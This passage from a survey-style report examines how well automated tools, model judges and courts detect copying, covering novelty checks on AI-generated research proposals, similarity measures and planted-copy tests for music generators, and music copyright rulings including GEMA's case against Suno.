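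Automated tools did far worse on the same documents. Gupta and Pruthi gave the 12 confirmed copies to OpenScholar, a system that searches 45 million papers with embeddings and keywords, and it named the true source for only one. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, found none. The documents scored 5 had also passed the novelty checks of the systems that produced them.

To find out where detection fails, the researchers had GPT-4o disguise 480 existing papers as new proposals. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were given both a proposal and its source, each detected the copy about 89% of the time. When they had to find the source through a search engine for academic papers, the rates fell to 51.3% for Claude and 68.5% for GPT-4o. Claude identified 1.3% from memory alone. OpenScholar and Turnitin each missed all 36 disguised proposals they were given. Most failures therefore came from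 the search, since the models usually detected a copy when given the source.

*AgentRxiv* (2025), a later paper on automated research, addressed the criticism. Its researchers ran the abstracts of their system's best papers through three plagiarism detectors, which found nothing. They call this a first-pass measure and say the field needs more large studies like Gupta and Pruthi's. The result is only weakly reassuring, because a leading detector also found nothing in the confirmed copies.

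### Checking a model judge

The 480 disguised papers were all copies, so the 89% does not show how often the judges would accuse an original proposal. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested for both missed copies and false accusations. The team had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite each of 95 recent machine-learning papers as a new proposal at four levels of disguise, making 380 copies. At most 2% of a copy's six-word sequences could come from the source. Each novelty check then received a copy and up to 20 earlier papers, including the source. The team repeated the test with the source removed, leaving no copied paper to find. They also ran the checks on 400 generated ideas that other researchers went on to publish at least in part.

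| Novelty check | Copies rejected (of 380) | Rejected without the source (of 380) | Later-published ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | 380 | 359 | 96.0% |
| The AI Scientist, first version | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |
| ScholarEval | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |

All five checks used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, so the differences come from the questions it received and the rules for combining its answers. The check from Si and colleagues caught every copy because it rejected almost everything. In Gupta and Pruthi's study, an earlier version rejected only about 1% of proposals and let copies through. The newer test used a later judge and supplied a list of closely related papers, and the same method was too strict instead of too lenient.

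ClaimNov is the researchers' own tool. It splits a proposal into claims, compares each with claims in earlier papers, and gives the judge the results. The judge rejected 1.5% of the later-published ideas with that list of claims and 11.8% without it. ClaimNov and CoI-Agent did not differ significantly once the researchers accounted for related test cases. The same model disguised the copies and judged them, which may have made the copies easier to recognise.

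Comparing a proposal with one paper at a time causes a different error, in which the proposal is judged novel because no single paper is close enough. *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (2025) gives examples where this happened even though several papers had a similar purpose. This kind of check could easily miss a proposal assembled from two or three papers, which Gupta and Pruthi's experts would score as a 4.

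Planted copies show whether a judge finds known answers. For real outputs, testers compare the judge with people, usually by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a model judge labelled answers for memorization, and its labels matched the combined verdict of five experts in 89% of cases. The kappa of 0.77 implies that about 52% agreement would be expected by chance. Pairs of experts had kappas between 0.62 and 0.88, so the judge agreed with the experts about as much as they agreed with each other.

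That result does not carry over to other tasks. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey, describes an experiment in which language models agreed with expert reviewers on the novelty of research ideas less than human raters did. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people and three model judges scored legal reasoning about human rights cases. The model judges' agreement with each other on how comprehensive the reasoning was came to 0.41, on a scale where 0 means chance, while the people's was 0.09. Each model judge's scores correlated only weakly with the people's average, at 0.16 to 0.33, partly because the people disagreed so much that their average was an unreliable target. Still, replacing one model judge with a panel of three would give more consistent scores without necessarily bringing them closer to the experts' view.

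## Music: testing similarity measures on planted copies

A program can compare two texts word by word, but music has no single sequence to compare, so anyone measuring copying first has to choose a layer, such as the recorded sound or the melody. A music generator can reproduce part of a recording. It can also have a new voice sing an old melody over different chords, in another key and at another speed. Almost none of the sound would then match the original, yet most listeners would recognise the song.

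| Layer | How researchers compare it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Spectrogram distance, audio fingerprint | Misses a new performance of the same song |
| Melody | Note-by-note matching | Needs the notes, which are hard to extract from a full mix |
| Harmony | Chord-by-chord comparison, cover-song matching | Unrelated songs share chord progressions |
| Rhythm | Times at which notes start | Unrelated songs share rhythms |
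| Overall sound | Embeddings such as CLAP | Unrelated songs in one style sound alike |

A spectrogram shows how much energy a sound has at each frequency over time. A mel spectrogram spaces the frequencies roughly as human hearing does, and a program can compare two of them as images. An audio fingerprint keeps only the strongest peaks, and a program searches for the same pattern in another recording. Cover-song matching reduces the sound to its pitches and searches for passages that line up, so it can match recordings that differ in tempo and instruments. CLAP is a network trained on sounds paired with written descriptions, so its embeddings tend to reflect the type of sound.

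A match in some elements of music is stronger evidence of copying than a match in others. Lu, Geist and colleagues (2025) point out in *MelodySim* that much rock, pop and folk music shares the same three chords and similar drum patterns, so a match in these is like a stock phrase shared by two texts. *Understanding Human Perception of Music Plagiarism Through a Computational Approach* (2026) examines melody, rhythm and chord progression separately, and attributes the disagreement between existing algorithms to a lack of common standards.

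### Planted copies in six genres

In a planted-copy test, researchers insert copied material themselves, so they know the right answer. Batlle-Roca, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Assessing Data Replication in Music Generation with Music Similarity Metrics*, used this design to test five measures on audio:

- CoverID, a cover-song matcher.
- CLAP score, the cosine similarity between two songs' CLAP embeddings.
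- DEfNet score, the same calculation with a network trained to recognise similar music from the catalogue data of Discogs, a record database.
- KL divergence, which compares the labels that an audio classifier assigns to each song.
- Fréchet Audio Distance (FAD), which compares the spread of embeddings in two collections.

If the classifier gives label i the probability pᵢ for one song and qᵢ for the other, then

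KL = sum over all labels of pᵢ × log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The result depends on which song comes first, so the researchers calculated it both ways and took the average.

The researchers used 30-second Spotify previews from six genres: heavy metal, afrobeats, techno, dub, cumbia and bolero. In each genre, 400 songs stood in for a model's training data and another 400 served as the base for fake outputs. They made each fake by pasting an excerpt from a song in the first group into a song from the second, at a random point. The excerpt filled 5%, 10%, 15%, 25% or 50% of the clip, which is 1.5 to 15 seconds. They made ten fakes per song at each of these five lengths, for a total of 120,000 clips. As a baseline, they compared the 400 training songs in each genre with one another.

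| Measure | Smallest copied share that differed from the baseline | Score tracked the amount copied |
|---|---|---|
| CLAP | 5% in all genres | yes |
| DEfNet | 5% in all genres | yes |
| CoverID | 5% in three genres, 10% in the other three | yes |
| KL divergence | 5% | no |
| FAD | none | no |

KL divergence separated copies from the baseline but scored a clip with 5% copied audio about the same as one with 50%. In dub, its average distance was smaller between unrelated songs (0.757) than between a song and its planted copy (0.862). FAD always scored the baseline as more similar than the copies. Batlle-Roca and colleagues suspect that they chose the wrong embedding network. Another possible reason is that FAD compares whole collections, and their baseline compared the training songs with themselves. If they calculated FAD over the full set, the baseline distance would have been close to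 zero regardless of whether FAD can detect copying.

They built the other four measures into a free tool called MiRA, which they say can detect copying above 10% of a clip. That figure comes from a statistical test of whether groups of scores differ. With 4,000 fakes and 160,000 baseline pairs, a small average difference is enough to pass the test, so many individual copies could still score no higher than an unrelated song. The study gives no rate of misses or false alarms for single songs, and MiRA's users have to choose their own threshold. The researchers recommend a control group of related songs that the model never saw, which would serve the same purpose as text written after a language model's training.

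The copies were also the easiest kind to find, because the researchers pasted the audio in unchanged, without shifting its pitch or adding reverberation. They acknowledge that fingerprinting might have been enough to detect these copies. They had no outputs from a real generator to test. MiRA's results therefore show which measures respond when a recording reappears in another, but not how any of them would handle a re-sung chorus.

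### Shrinking the training set

Bralios, Wichern and colleagues (2023), in *Generation or Replication*, produced real copies by making a model, Tango, overfit. Tango generates ten-second clips of general sounds, such as sneezes and crowds, from a text description. Its training set, AudioCaps, has about 45,000 clips. They trained two more versions, one on 1,000 of these clips and one on 5,000, then prompted each model with the descriptions from its own training set.

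To search for copies, they turned every clip into a vector in two ways, by flattening a coarse mel spectrogram into a list of numbers and by using CLAP. Some sounds resemble almost everything, so they corrected each score for this:

adjusted score = cosine(output, training clip) − 0.5 × average cosine between the output and its five nearest clips in an unrelated collection

They inspected every pair above a threshold by hand and counted it as a copy only if a complex pattern of sound was nearly identical in both. Steady noise and constant tones did not count.

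With 1,000 training clips, over 90% of the outputs were almost identical to training clips. Both kinds of vector found these copies, though the spectrogram separated them more clearly from other sounds. With 5,000 clips, the researchers set each search's threshold to return 178 pairs. The spectrogram search found 31 real copies and the CLAP search found 28, but only two copies appeared in both lists. For the full model, each method found about a dozen likely copies among some 45,000 outputs, and the researchers estimated an overall rate of 5 to 10 copies per 10,000 outputs.

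Copying thus increased as the training set shrank, but because all three models trained for the same number of steps, the model with 1,000 clips presumably also processed each clip about 45 times as often as the full model did. The team found no outputs that copied any of the 88 groups of duplicate clips in the full AudioCaps set. Language models, by contrast, reproduce text more often when it is repeated in their training data.

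Bralios and colleagues conclude that spectrograms detect copies more reliably than embeddings. The evidence for this is the clearer separation in the 1,000-clip model, since the counts of 31 and 28 copies hardly differ. The small overlap between the two searches matters more for anyone planning a test, because either search alone would have reported only about half of the 57 copies they found together. A third method might have found more. In each list, five out of six flagged pairs were false alarms, so the count also depends on people checking the results.

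### What the Stable Audio checks rest on

Stability AI used a similar two-stage check on its own music generators. In *Long-Form Music Generation with Latent Diffusion*, Evans, Zukowski and colleagues (2024) describe Stable Audio 2, which was trained on 806,284 audio files and produces tracks of up to 4 minutes 45 seconds. They used CLAP to identify 5,566 repeated recordings in the training set, which were the most likely to be memorized. They generated music from the descriptions of these recordings and from 586 unrelated prompts, then listened to the 50 outputs closest to any training file by CLAP and found no copies.

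In *Stable Audio Open*, Evans, Parker and colleagues (2024) repeated the procedure on a model trained on 486,492 freely licensed recordings. They added 11,000 prompts drawn at random from the training data and again found no copies, only generic resemblances in sounds such as a storm or a 1,000-hertz tone.

The team was right to take its prompts from the training data, pay special attention to repeated items, and put its closest pairs online for anyone to hear. But the result depends on CLAP placing a copy among the top 50, and in the Tango experiment CLAP missed 29 of the 31 copies that the spectrogram search found. The team also used CLAP to identify the repeated recordings, so any weakness in CLAP would affect both steps.

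The number 50 is unrelated to how many copies there might be. At the rate Bralios and colleagues estimated for the full Tango model, 5,566 outputs would contain three to six copies. Fifty places would be plenty for these if CLAP ranked copies first, but only about one in 190 of the pairs it flagged for that model was a copy. Copies are probably more common at the top of the list, though nobody has measured how much more common. Tango's rate may also not apply to Stable Audio, because the training sets differ greatly in size and content.

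A short copied passage might also hardly change the embedding of a whole track, as happens when one vector represents an entire scientific paper. Three copied seconds are 10% of a MiRA clip but about 1% of Stable Audio 2's longest tracks, and neither paper mentions searching shorter segments.

The heading in *Stable Audio Open* appropriately limits the claim to exact copies, since the study gives no evidence about melodies. The earlier paper wrongly calls its check "exhaustive". A stronger check would plant known copies among the outputs, count how many reach the top 50, and test whether listeners can pick them out without being told which they are. Any published check is still useful because reporting on training data, memorization and related questions remains limited for music generators, as Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans (2026) note in *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music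 Audio*.

### Comparing written melodies

Some generators produce notes instead of sound, usually as MIDI files, which list the pitch, start and length of each note. A program can then compare melodies directly. Wang, Min and Xia (2024), in *Whole-Song Hierarchical Generation of Symbolic Music Using Cascaded Diffusion Models*, did this for a generator trained on about 800 pop songs. They cut each generated melody into two-bar segments and searched for the most similar segment in the training set, after transposing the training songs into all twelve keys. Their rule-based score counts notes with the same pitch (ignoring the octave) and the same starting time:

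note overlap = 2 × shared notes / (notes in segment 1 + notes in segment 2)

If a segment of eight notes and one of ten share six notes, they score 12/18, or 0.67. The rule requires exact starting times, so moving a whole melody by half a beat would ruin its score, just as one extra word ruins a position-by-position match in text. The researchers therefore also used a trained network that encodes a melody's pitch contour and rhythm as separate vectors, and compared segments by the cosine similarity of each vector.

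The researchers checked the similarity scores with real songs that the model had never seen and with two "copy-bots". One bot assembled melodies by taking each bar from a different place in the training set. The other encoded training melodies as vectors, added noise and turned the noisy vectors back into notes.

| Source of the melodies | Note overlap | Pitch contour | Rhythm |
|---|---|---|---|
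| Unseen real songs | 0.657 | 0.864 | 0.832 |
| Bot copying bar by bar | 0.711 | 0.862 | 0.828 |
| Bot copying with noise | 0.689 | 0.909 | 0.856 |
| Their generator | 0.653 | 0.874 | 0.818 |

The learned scores were slightly lower for the bar-by-bar bot than for the unseen songs. They did respond to the noisy copies, for which the contour score rose by 0.045. Note overlap rose for both bots, but more for the bar-by-bar bot. A tester who expects both kinds of copying needs both learned scores and note overlap.

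The first row also shows that the baseline is high. A typical two-bar phrase from a real song that the model never saw shares about two thirds of its notes with some phrase in the training set. This is because pop melodies are short and use few notes, so a search through every training phrase in all twelve keys will find a close one.

Wang and colleagues conclude that their generator has a very low risk of copying. Its average scores resemble those of unseen songs, but rare copies barely change an average, as was the case with text. If 5% of the generator's segments were perfect copies, each scoring 1, average note overlap would rise by less than 0.02, which is small compared with the 0.13 standard deviation of the generator's scores. The share of segments above a high cut-off would have been more informative.

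Ou and Wang (2025), in *PhraseVAE and PhraseLDM*, give each song its own yes or no. They write out the melody as a string of symbols and calculate its word error rate against every training song, which is the edit distance divided by the length of the reference. Let d₁ be the distance to the nearest training song and d₂ the distance to the second nearest. The song counts as memorized if

d₁ / d₂ < 1/3

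If a generated melody has a distance of 0.2 from the nearest training song and 0.9 from the second nearest, the ratio is 0.22 and the test flags it. If the distances are 0.7 and 0.8, the ratio is 0.88 and the melody passes. The second-nearest song serves as a control, because a melody made of common phrases should be about equally close to several songs.

The researchers compared two versions of a generator that compresses each bar of each instrument into a vector. With vectors of 64 numbers, none of 20 generated songs counted as memorized. With 128 numbers, 20% did after 140,000 training steps and 55% after 170,000. The model that copied most also had the best score for phrase quality, which measures how closely generated music resembles the training data in general, so a developer choosing by that score alone would have picked it.

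The ratio can miss copies. If the training set contains two versions of the copied song, d₁ and d₂ will be nearly equal and the test won't flag the copy, much as counterfactual memorization overlooks text with many duplicates. The ratio compares whole melodies, so a copied chorus in an otherwise new song might not bring it below a third. The test also flagged one of 20 real songs. A sample of 20 songs is also small, since a model that copied one song in ten would still have a 12% chance of producing no copies in it.

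### Planted copies in written music

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SSIMuse*, applied MiRA's design to notes instead of recordings. They inserted one, two, four or eight bars of one pop piece into a 16-bar clip of another, sometimes stretched or squeezed in time. Their own measure represents each piece as a grid of time against pitch and computes the Jaccard similarity of the filled cells. It tries all twelve transpositions, many shifts in time and 17 changes of speed, and keeps the best score after a penalty for large changes. A second term compares note density.

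The researchers compared their measure with CLAP and MERT, two embedding networks for music, and with BMM-Det, a melody matcher from *Fine-Grained Music Plagiarism Detection* (2021). BMM-Det pairs the notes of one melody with those of another and tolerates transposition and changed durations. All four scores rose with the number of copied bars, but the two embedding scores stayed in a narrow, high range, so a short copy scored about the same as no copy. BMM-Det had trouble with single bars. When the researchers stretched the copies and switched off their own measure's search over speeds, its score no longer rose reliably with the amount copied.

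They then tested the methods on 29 real pairs of an original song and an alleged imitation. For each imitation, every method ranked the 29 originals and scored a hit if it put the right one first.

| Method | Right source first, of 29 | Right source first, 18 infringement cases |
|---|---|---|
| BMM-Det | 24 | 8 |
| SSIMuse | 23 | 9 |
| MERT | 16 | 9 |
| CLAP | 12 | 5 |

The 18 cases in the last column come from court decisions, and each method had to choose among 39 songs. CLAP responded to a second and a half of pasted audio in MiRA, but here it missed most of the sources. It was at a disadvantage because Ji and colleagues rendered every melody with the same piano sound, which removed the instrument differences that an audio embedding partly relies on. Still, this test isolates the tune, which is often the subject of plagiarism disputes. With only 18 cases, the difference between eight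 and nine hits is not meaningful.

### Models trained to find plagiarism

Most disputed music exists as recordings, so newer work tries to compare melodies without a written score. Lu and colleagues focused on melody because a study of 17 lawsuits found that courts gave it priority. They took 1,568 pieces and made three variants of each, keeping the melody nearly intact while changing instruments, muting tracks, breaking up chords, and shifting the pitch and tempo. They then trained a network on top of MERT to place ten-second segments with the same melody close together and unrelated ones far apart. Their method flags two pieces as plagiarism if more than 20% of the segments in each have a match scoring above 0.5 in the other.

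On 546 related and 546 unrelated pairs, the model was right 97% of the time. It found every related pair, though 78 of those were a track compared with itself, and it wrongly flagged about 6% of the unrelated ones. In a search where one pair in a thousand was a real copy, that rate would produce about 60 false alarms for each copy found.

It is also uncertain whether the model responds to melody. In a listening test, 12 people rated the variants' melodic similarity at 4.5 out of 7 and their similarity in everything else at 3.9, while unrelated pairs scored about 2 on both scales. Because the variants were also alike in ways other than melody, the model could have done well by matching texture. Lu and colleagues noticed signs of this, because whole songs showed up as similar where only the repeats of a melody should have. Tests on real plagiarism cases remain future work.

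*Real-World Music Plagiarism Detection with Music Segment Transcription System* (Go, 2025) describes a system that transcribes meaningful segments from a recording and scores several musical features. In *Music Plagiarism Detection* (2026), Go and Kim acknowledge that much research, including their own earlier work, never defined the task clearly, which made results hard to apply in practice. To support a clearer definition, they introduced a dataset called Similar Music Pair, which contains 70 real allegations and the times at which the two songs are said to resemble each other.

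Koutsikos, Prokopiou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards AI-Generated Music Plagiarism Detection as a Version Identification Problem*, built a test of 350,654 pairs from these allegations. They cut 20-second excerpts from the disputed passages, changed the pitch and speed of some, and fed others into three audio generators that can imitate an input recording. They then tried CLEWS, a network for matching cover versions, with one distance threshold for all pairs. They also trained a classifier on the differences in 512 separate coordinates of the CLEWS embedding and on summary statistics, instead of a single distance. In the table, recall is the share of copies found, and precision is the share of flagged pairs that were copies.

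| Kind of copy | Threshold: recall | Threshold: precision | Classifier: recall | Classifier: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original with changed pitch or speed | 95.2% | 96.9% | 99.3% | 87.2% |
| Alleged human plagiarism | 30.6% | 98.0% | 86.5% | 97.3% |
| AI re-synthesis | 15.0% | 84.3% | 56.5% | 75.1% |
| AI re-synthesis with changed pitch or speed | 10.3% | 79.0% | 50.0% | 72.0% |

A developer who tested the threshold only on altered originals would report that it finds 95% of copies, but it finds only 15% of those that passed through a generator. The 15% is probably somewhat too low, because two thirds of the unrelated pairs were ones that CLEWS places close together, which forces a strict threshold. The researchers also count every re-synthesis as a copy because of how they made it, and they report no listening test to confirm that people would still recognise the original.

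The classifier's history shows how a planted-copy test can go wrong. At first, its inputs included five indicators of whether each excerpt contained singing. A version that used only these indicators scored 0.836 on a combined measure that favours precision, higher than the final classifier's 0.803. The presence of singing happened to reveal which procedure had produced a pair, so the classifier could label pairs without comparing any music. Koutsikos and colleagues noticed this and removed the indicators. They recommend the final classifier only for choosing cases for experts to examine, but its recall is about one half, so the experts would not see about half of the AI copies.

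## Music in court: judges, musicologists and listeners

Software can pick out suspicious pairs of songs, but in a lawsuit a judge or jury decides whether the later song copied something that belongs to the earlier song's author. Similarity scores don't measure ownership. Two songs can share most of their notes without infringement if nobody owns those notes.

### Experts first, then ordinary listeners

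Plaintiffs can seldom prove directly that a songwriter copied. Instead, they usually show that the defendant had a reasonable opportunity to hear the earlier song ("access") and that the two songs are substantially similar. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, described this approach in *Gray v. Hudson* (2022).

To prove substantial similarity, a plaintiff must pass two tests. For the extrinsic test, musicologists compare the elements of the songs, and the court disregards those that copyright doesn't protect, such as commonplace phrases and the conventions of a genre. For the intrinsic test, jurors decide without expert help whether an ordinary listener would find the songs similar. Appeal judges are reluctant to overrule a jury on the intrinsic test, but they can decide the extrinsic test themselves.

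Setting aside common elements works much like the baselines for memorized text, but courts judge how common a phrase is from the older songs that experts find and present at trial, rather than by measuring it.

A plaintiff could easily prove access if the developer's training data include the song, but would still have to show the same degree of similarity. Some earlier Ninth Circuit decisions accepted weaker similarity when a defendant had a high degree of access, but the court abandoned that rule in 2020 in a case about Led Zeppelin.

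### Eight notes from "Dark Horse"

*Gray v. Hudson* concerned an ostinato, a short instrumental figure that repeats through a song. Three Christian hip-hop artists claimed that Katy Perry's hit "Dark Horse" (2013) had copied the ostinato of their song "Joyful Noise" (2008). If each note gets the number of its place in the minor scale, the two figures are:

- "Dark Horse": 3-3-3-3-2-2-1-5, played twice
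- "Joyful Noise": 3-3-3-3-2-2-2-1, then 3-3-3-3-2-2-2-6

All the notes have the same length. The two songs agree at 12 of 16 positions, or 75%.

The plaintiffs' musicologist, Todd Decker, listed five or six similarities, including length, rhythm, melodic shape and quality of sound. He conceded that none would have been enough alone and based his opinion on the combination. Lawrence Ferrara, for the defence, pointed out that "Jolly Old Saint Nicholas" also contains the sequence 3-3-3-3-2-2, and that "Merrily We Roll Along" contains a similar one. The jury awarded the plaintiffs about $2.8 million, based on 22.5% of the song's net profits.

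The trial judge threw out the verdict, and the Ninth Circuit agreed. *Gray v. Hudson Rules on Copyrightability of Musical Elements*, by the law firm Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman, reports that the appeal judges treated elements such as the even rhythm as common building blocks, and tone colour and texture as too abstract to copyright. Another firm, Lowe Law, quotes the court as calling the notes "a two-note snippet of a descending minor scale, with some notes repeated". Lowe Law finds the outcome disturbing. The plaintiffs' lawyer had argued that copyright must protect a simple and distinctive eight-note melody, and cited Beethoven's Fifth Symphony.

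The trial judge added that if the combination deserved any copyright, that copyright would be "thin", meaning that only a virtually identical work could infringe it. A similarity test that followed this rule would need a higher threshold when less of the reference work is protected. A single cut-off for all songs would treat "Dark Horse" like any other song that shares 75% of its notes with the reference.

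### "Blurred Lines" and the limits of review

A similar argument had succeeded four years earlier in the Ninth Circuit's *Pharrell Williams v. Frankie Gaye* (2018). The majority let stand a jury's finding that Robin Thicke and Pharrell Williams's "Blurred Lines" infringed Marvin Gaye's "Got To Give It Up". According to Stanford's summary, *Williams v. Gaye*, the judges gave Gaye's song broad protection because composers are not confined to a narrow range of expression. Judge Nguyen wrote in dissent that the songs differed in melody, harmony and rhythm (IPWatchdog, *Ninth Circuit says ‘Blurred Lines’ Infringed*, 2018). She also accused the Gaye family's musicologist of picking brief snippets and combining elements that nobody can own.

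The two cases differ partly because of procedure, so they don't necessarily show a change of mind about music. The majority in 2018 relied on rules that require deference to a jury and described its decision as narrow, according to Jones Day's *Blurred Lines Between Inspiration and Infringement* (2018). The verdict therefore shows that one jury found infringement and that the appeal judges saw no legal ground to intervene. But researchers who test software against verdicts have to count it as a plain "yes".

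### The German test

In Germany, professional judges decide music copyright cases without a jury. They first ask whether the original expresses its composer's free creative choices. The simplest sequences of notes and familiar rhythms don't qualify, though a new arrangement of familiar material can. The standard is the perception of people who are reasonably familiar with music and receptive to it.

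The judges then ask whether an average music listener would still recognise the creative elements in the other piece. Copying a small part is enough to infringe if that part expresses the composer's own creation, even if the two pieces give different overall impressions. A score that averages over a whole song could miss such a part.

A court has already used this test to decide a case about a music generator. GEMA, which collects royalties for composers in Germany, sued the American company Suno over six songs, and Munich Regional Court I (2026) ruled largely in GEMA's favour on 31 July. The court ordered Suno to stop using the six songs without permission and held it liable for damages on four of them. The ruling is not final, as the law firm Reed Smith notes in *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026), and GEMA's earlier case against OpenAI is also under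 appeal.

### Lyrics in, melody out

GEMA's employees and lawyers used versions 3.5 and 4 of Suno's generator. For each song they entered the original lyrics, the title and a style, such as "Disco, late 70s" for Boney M.'s "Rasputin". They gave no instructions about melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. They repeated each prompt between 4 and 176 times and gave the court the one output per song that they thought showed the infringement most clearly.

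The claim covered the compositions, not the lyrics or the original recordings. Matching lyrics in the output would have proved nothing, because the testers had typed them in. For "Mambo No. 5", GEMA claimed only the refrain, which Lou Bega's version added to an older piece by Pérez Prado.

| Song | Prompts | What the output kept | What it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | 176 | All four sections, the tempo, the key and a nearly identical refrain | No intro or outro; one rising phrase arrives a bar and a half early |
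| "Big in Japan" | 124 | The verse melody, almost note for note | Simpler chords before the refrain |
| "Daddy Cool" | 14 | The question in the verse and answer in the chorus; most of the sung melody | Simpler bass, some different chords, other string parts |
| "Forever Young" | 12 | The verse melody, apart from one passing note | Double the beat; no trumpet solo at the end |
| "Rasputin" | 8 | The rhythm of the verses and refrain, and the contrast between them | Different notes in the refrain; most of the accompaniment missing |
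| "Mambo No. 5" (refrain) | 4 | The melody and the alternating bass | Some notes a semitone lower |

The judges listened to the six originals at the hearing and compared them with the outputs by ear and in musical notation. Most of the notation came from an expert report for GEMA, and Suno's side had transcribed the notes differently in only a few places. Both sides had hired experts, and Suno also asked the court to appoint a neutral one. The judges refused because they considered themselves both average listeners and reasonably familiar with music, and held that the questions required no more expertise than that.

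Suno's expert conceded that parts of several songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Big in Japan", were at least slightly original. The judges rejected comparisons with older music, such as Suno's suggestion that "Forever Young" relied on Pachelbel's Canon.

"Rasputin" needed the most careful filtering, because part of its verse closely resembles a Turkish folk song, "Kâtibim". The court used notation that showed the original, Suno's output and the folk song on separate lines. It identified the composers' contribution as combining the folk-like verses with a new refrain in a contrasting style, and found the same combination in the output.

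A program would probably have had trouble recognising that refrain. Suno's output has much the same rhythm as the original but different notes, which the judges heard as a lower second voice to the original tune. A measure like note overlap would score this resemblance low, but the judges found the refrain easy to recognise.

The judges may have given too much weight to the rhythm of "Rasputin". As they acknowledged, the lyrics fix the number of syllables and influence where the stresses fall, so two settings of the same text are likely to share some of their rhythm without any copying. The melody of "Forever Young" is stronger evidence, because the lyrics cannot explain why the notes match.

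The judges also counted features that an American court might set aside after *Gray v. Hudson*, such as the cool synthesizer sound of "Big in Japan". Ignoring them would hardly weaken the case for "Big in Japan" or "Forever Young", whose verse melodies are nearly intact in the outputs. It would matter more for "Daddy Cool", which the judges treated separately, writing that the other five songs left no doubt. GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators* calls the outputs indistinguishable from the originals, which goes further than the judges, who described several of them as simplified versions.

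### From a recognisable tune to the model's weights

Munich Regional Court I also had to decide whether the songs were in the model itself, because storing them on servers in Germany would be a separate infringement. Its argument has the same structure as an extraction study. Suno did not dispute that it had trained on the six songs. The prompts contained no music, and the same words can be set to a slow ballad or a fast dance tune. The matches were too long and complex to be accidental, and Suno had not claimed that they were accidental. The judges concluded that the melodies must have come from the model.

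The judges considered it enough that the weights make a recognisable version of the song probable, and did not require an exact copy. An MP3 file also discards detail and still counts as a reproduction.

Suno objected that its weights can store less than 1% of its training data. The court rejected this because GEMA only had to show that the model contained six songs. The objection is also technically weak, since language models reproduce some books almost entirely and others hardly at all.

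Suno also argued that the lyrics had narrowed the choice of melodies and that the model had learned general patterns. Its own account of those patterns undermines this argument, because it comes close to describing memorization. In one submission, Suno said that if the training data contain several versions of a song, the model learns a stronger link between the song's title, genre and lyrics and its musical properties. It said that prompting with that information then leads to similar music, especially if the information is rare in the training data. Lyrics alone don't determine a melody, but they can lead a model trained on the song to reproduce its melody, much as the first 50 tokens of a text can lead a model to reproduce the rest in a completion test.

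The judges found support in research by Roh and colleagues, who gave Suno's model nonsense lyrics that imitated the sound, rhyme and rhythm of real ones. The model often produced music close to the original song. This suggests that it can retrieve a melody from the sound of the lyrics, even when the words are different.

The court refused to call an expert on memorization because Suno had not offered a plausible alternative explanation for the outputs. A neutral expert could still have run a control that neither side seems to have tried, having composers who didn't know "Forever Young" and another generator that had never trained on it set its lyrics in the style of 1980s synth pop. If their melodies had come no closer to the original than to other songs of the period, Suno's argument about the lyrics would have failed on evidence instead of musical reasoning.

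### What one chosen output can prove

Suno accused GEMA of provoking the results with thousands of prompts. GEMA had sent 3,779, but only 338 concerned the six songs. The court held that repetition did not steer the model, because each attempt started afresh with the same input and weights, and so the same probabilities. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, expects this finding to be a focal point.

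The judges were right that repetition doesn't change the probabilities, but it does make a rare output more likely to appear at least once. If one prompt in a hundred produces a recognisable copy, the formula that Hayes and colleagues used for text gives a 4% chance of at least one copy from four prompts and an 83% chance from 176.

Choosing the best of many outputs hardly matters when the question is whether the model can reproduce a song. A model that had not been trained on "Atemlos durch die Nacht" would not produce its refrain by chance in 176 attempts. Choosing the best output is a problem only when the similarity is slight, because the closest of 176 unrelated melodies will resemble the original more than the closest of four. The strongest evidence in the case is therefore "Forever Young", whose verse melody the model reproduced almost exactly after only 12 prompts.

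The judges also knew which song they were supposed to hear, and that can lead to false accusations, as it may have done with Gupta and Pruthi's experts. A fairer listening test would have mixed the six outputs with settings of unfamiliar lyrics and asked listeners to name any song they recognised. The melodies were so close that most listeners would probably have named the right songs.

GEMA's evidence cannot show how often the generator copies. The filed output proves one success per song, so the rate could be as low as one in 176 prompts (0.6%) for "Atemlos" and one in four for "Mambo No. 5", or as high as 100% for every song. GEMA said that its other attempts had also produced infringing music, but it filed none of those outputs for the six songs, even after Suno disputed the claim. The number of prompts also doesn't show how hard it was to produce a copy, because the testers may have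 continued after their first success.

Suno also returns two recordings for each request. If that held throughout GEMA's test, the 338 prompts produced 676 recordings, and the rates per recording could be half the rates per prompt. The court treated the remaining 3,441 prompts, which concerned other music, as irrelevant. They were irrelevant to the legal claim, but anyone estimating how many songs the model has memorized would need to know how many songs GEMA tried and how many produced no match.

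GEMA lost one of its claims because the rate was unknown. German law has a specific right for works that the public can call up whenever it wants, such as music on a streaming service. The judges held that a song does not meet that condition if it might take up to 176 identical prompts to appear. They granted GEMA's alternative claim under a broader right of communication to the public. For that claim, they considered it enough if only every fourth or every 176th input produced a similar song, because the service had 2.2 million visitors in a single month.

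It is unclear how many of those visitors would enter the full lyrics of a famous song. The court cited online tutorials for making cover versions with Suno as evidence that people do so. Suno replied that its terms forbid this and that it now blocks copyrighted lyrics, but GEMA maintained that the filters did not exist when GEMA sued. The result therefore applies to two versions of the generator under one kind of prompt. It provides no estimate of how often the generator reproduces existing songs when a user only describes the kind of song they want.

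### Melody scores against verdicts

The Munich judges did not use a similarity score. Several researchers have asked whether such scores would have matched the courts' verdicts in disputes between human songwriters.

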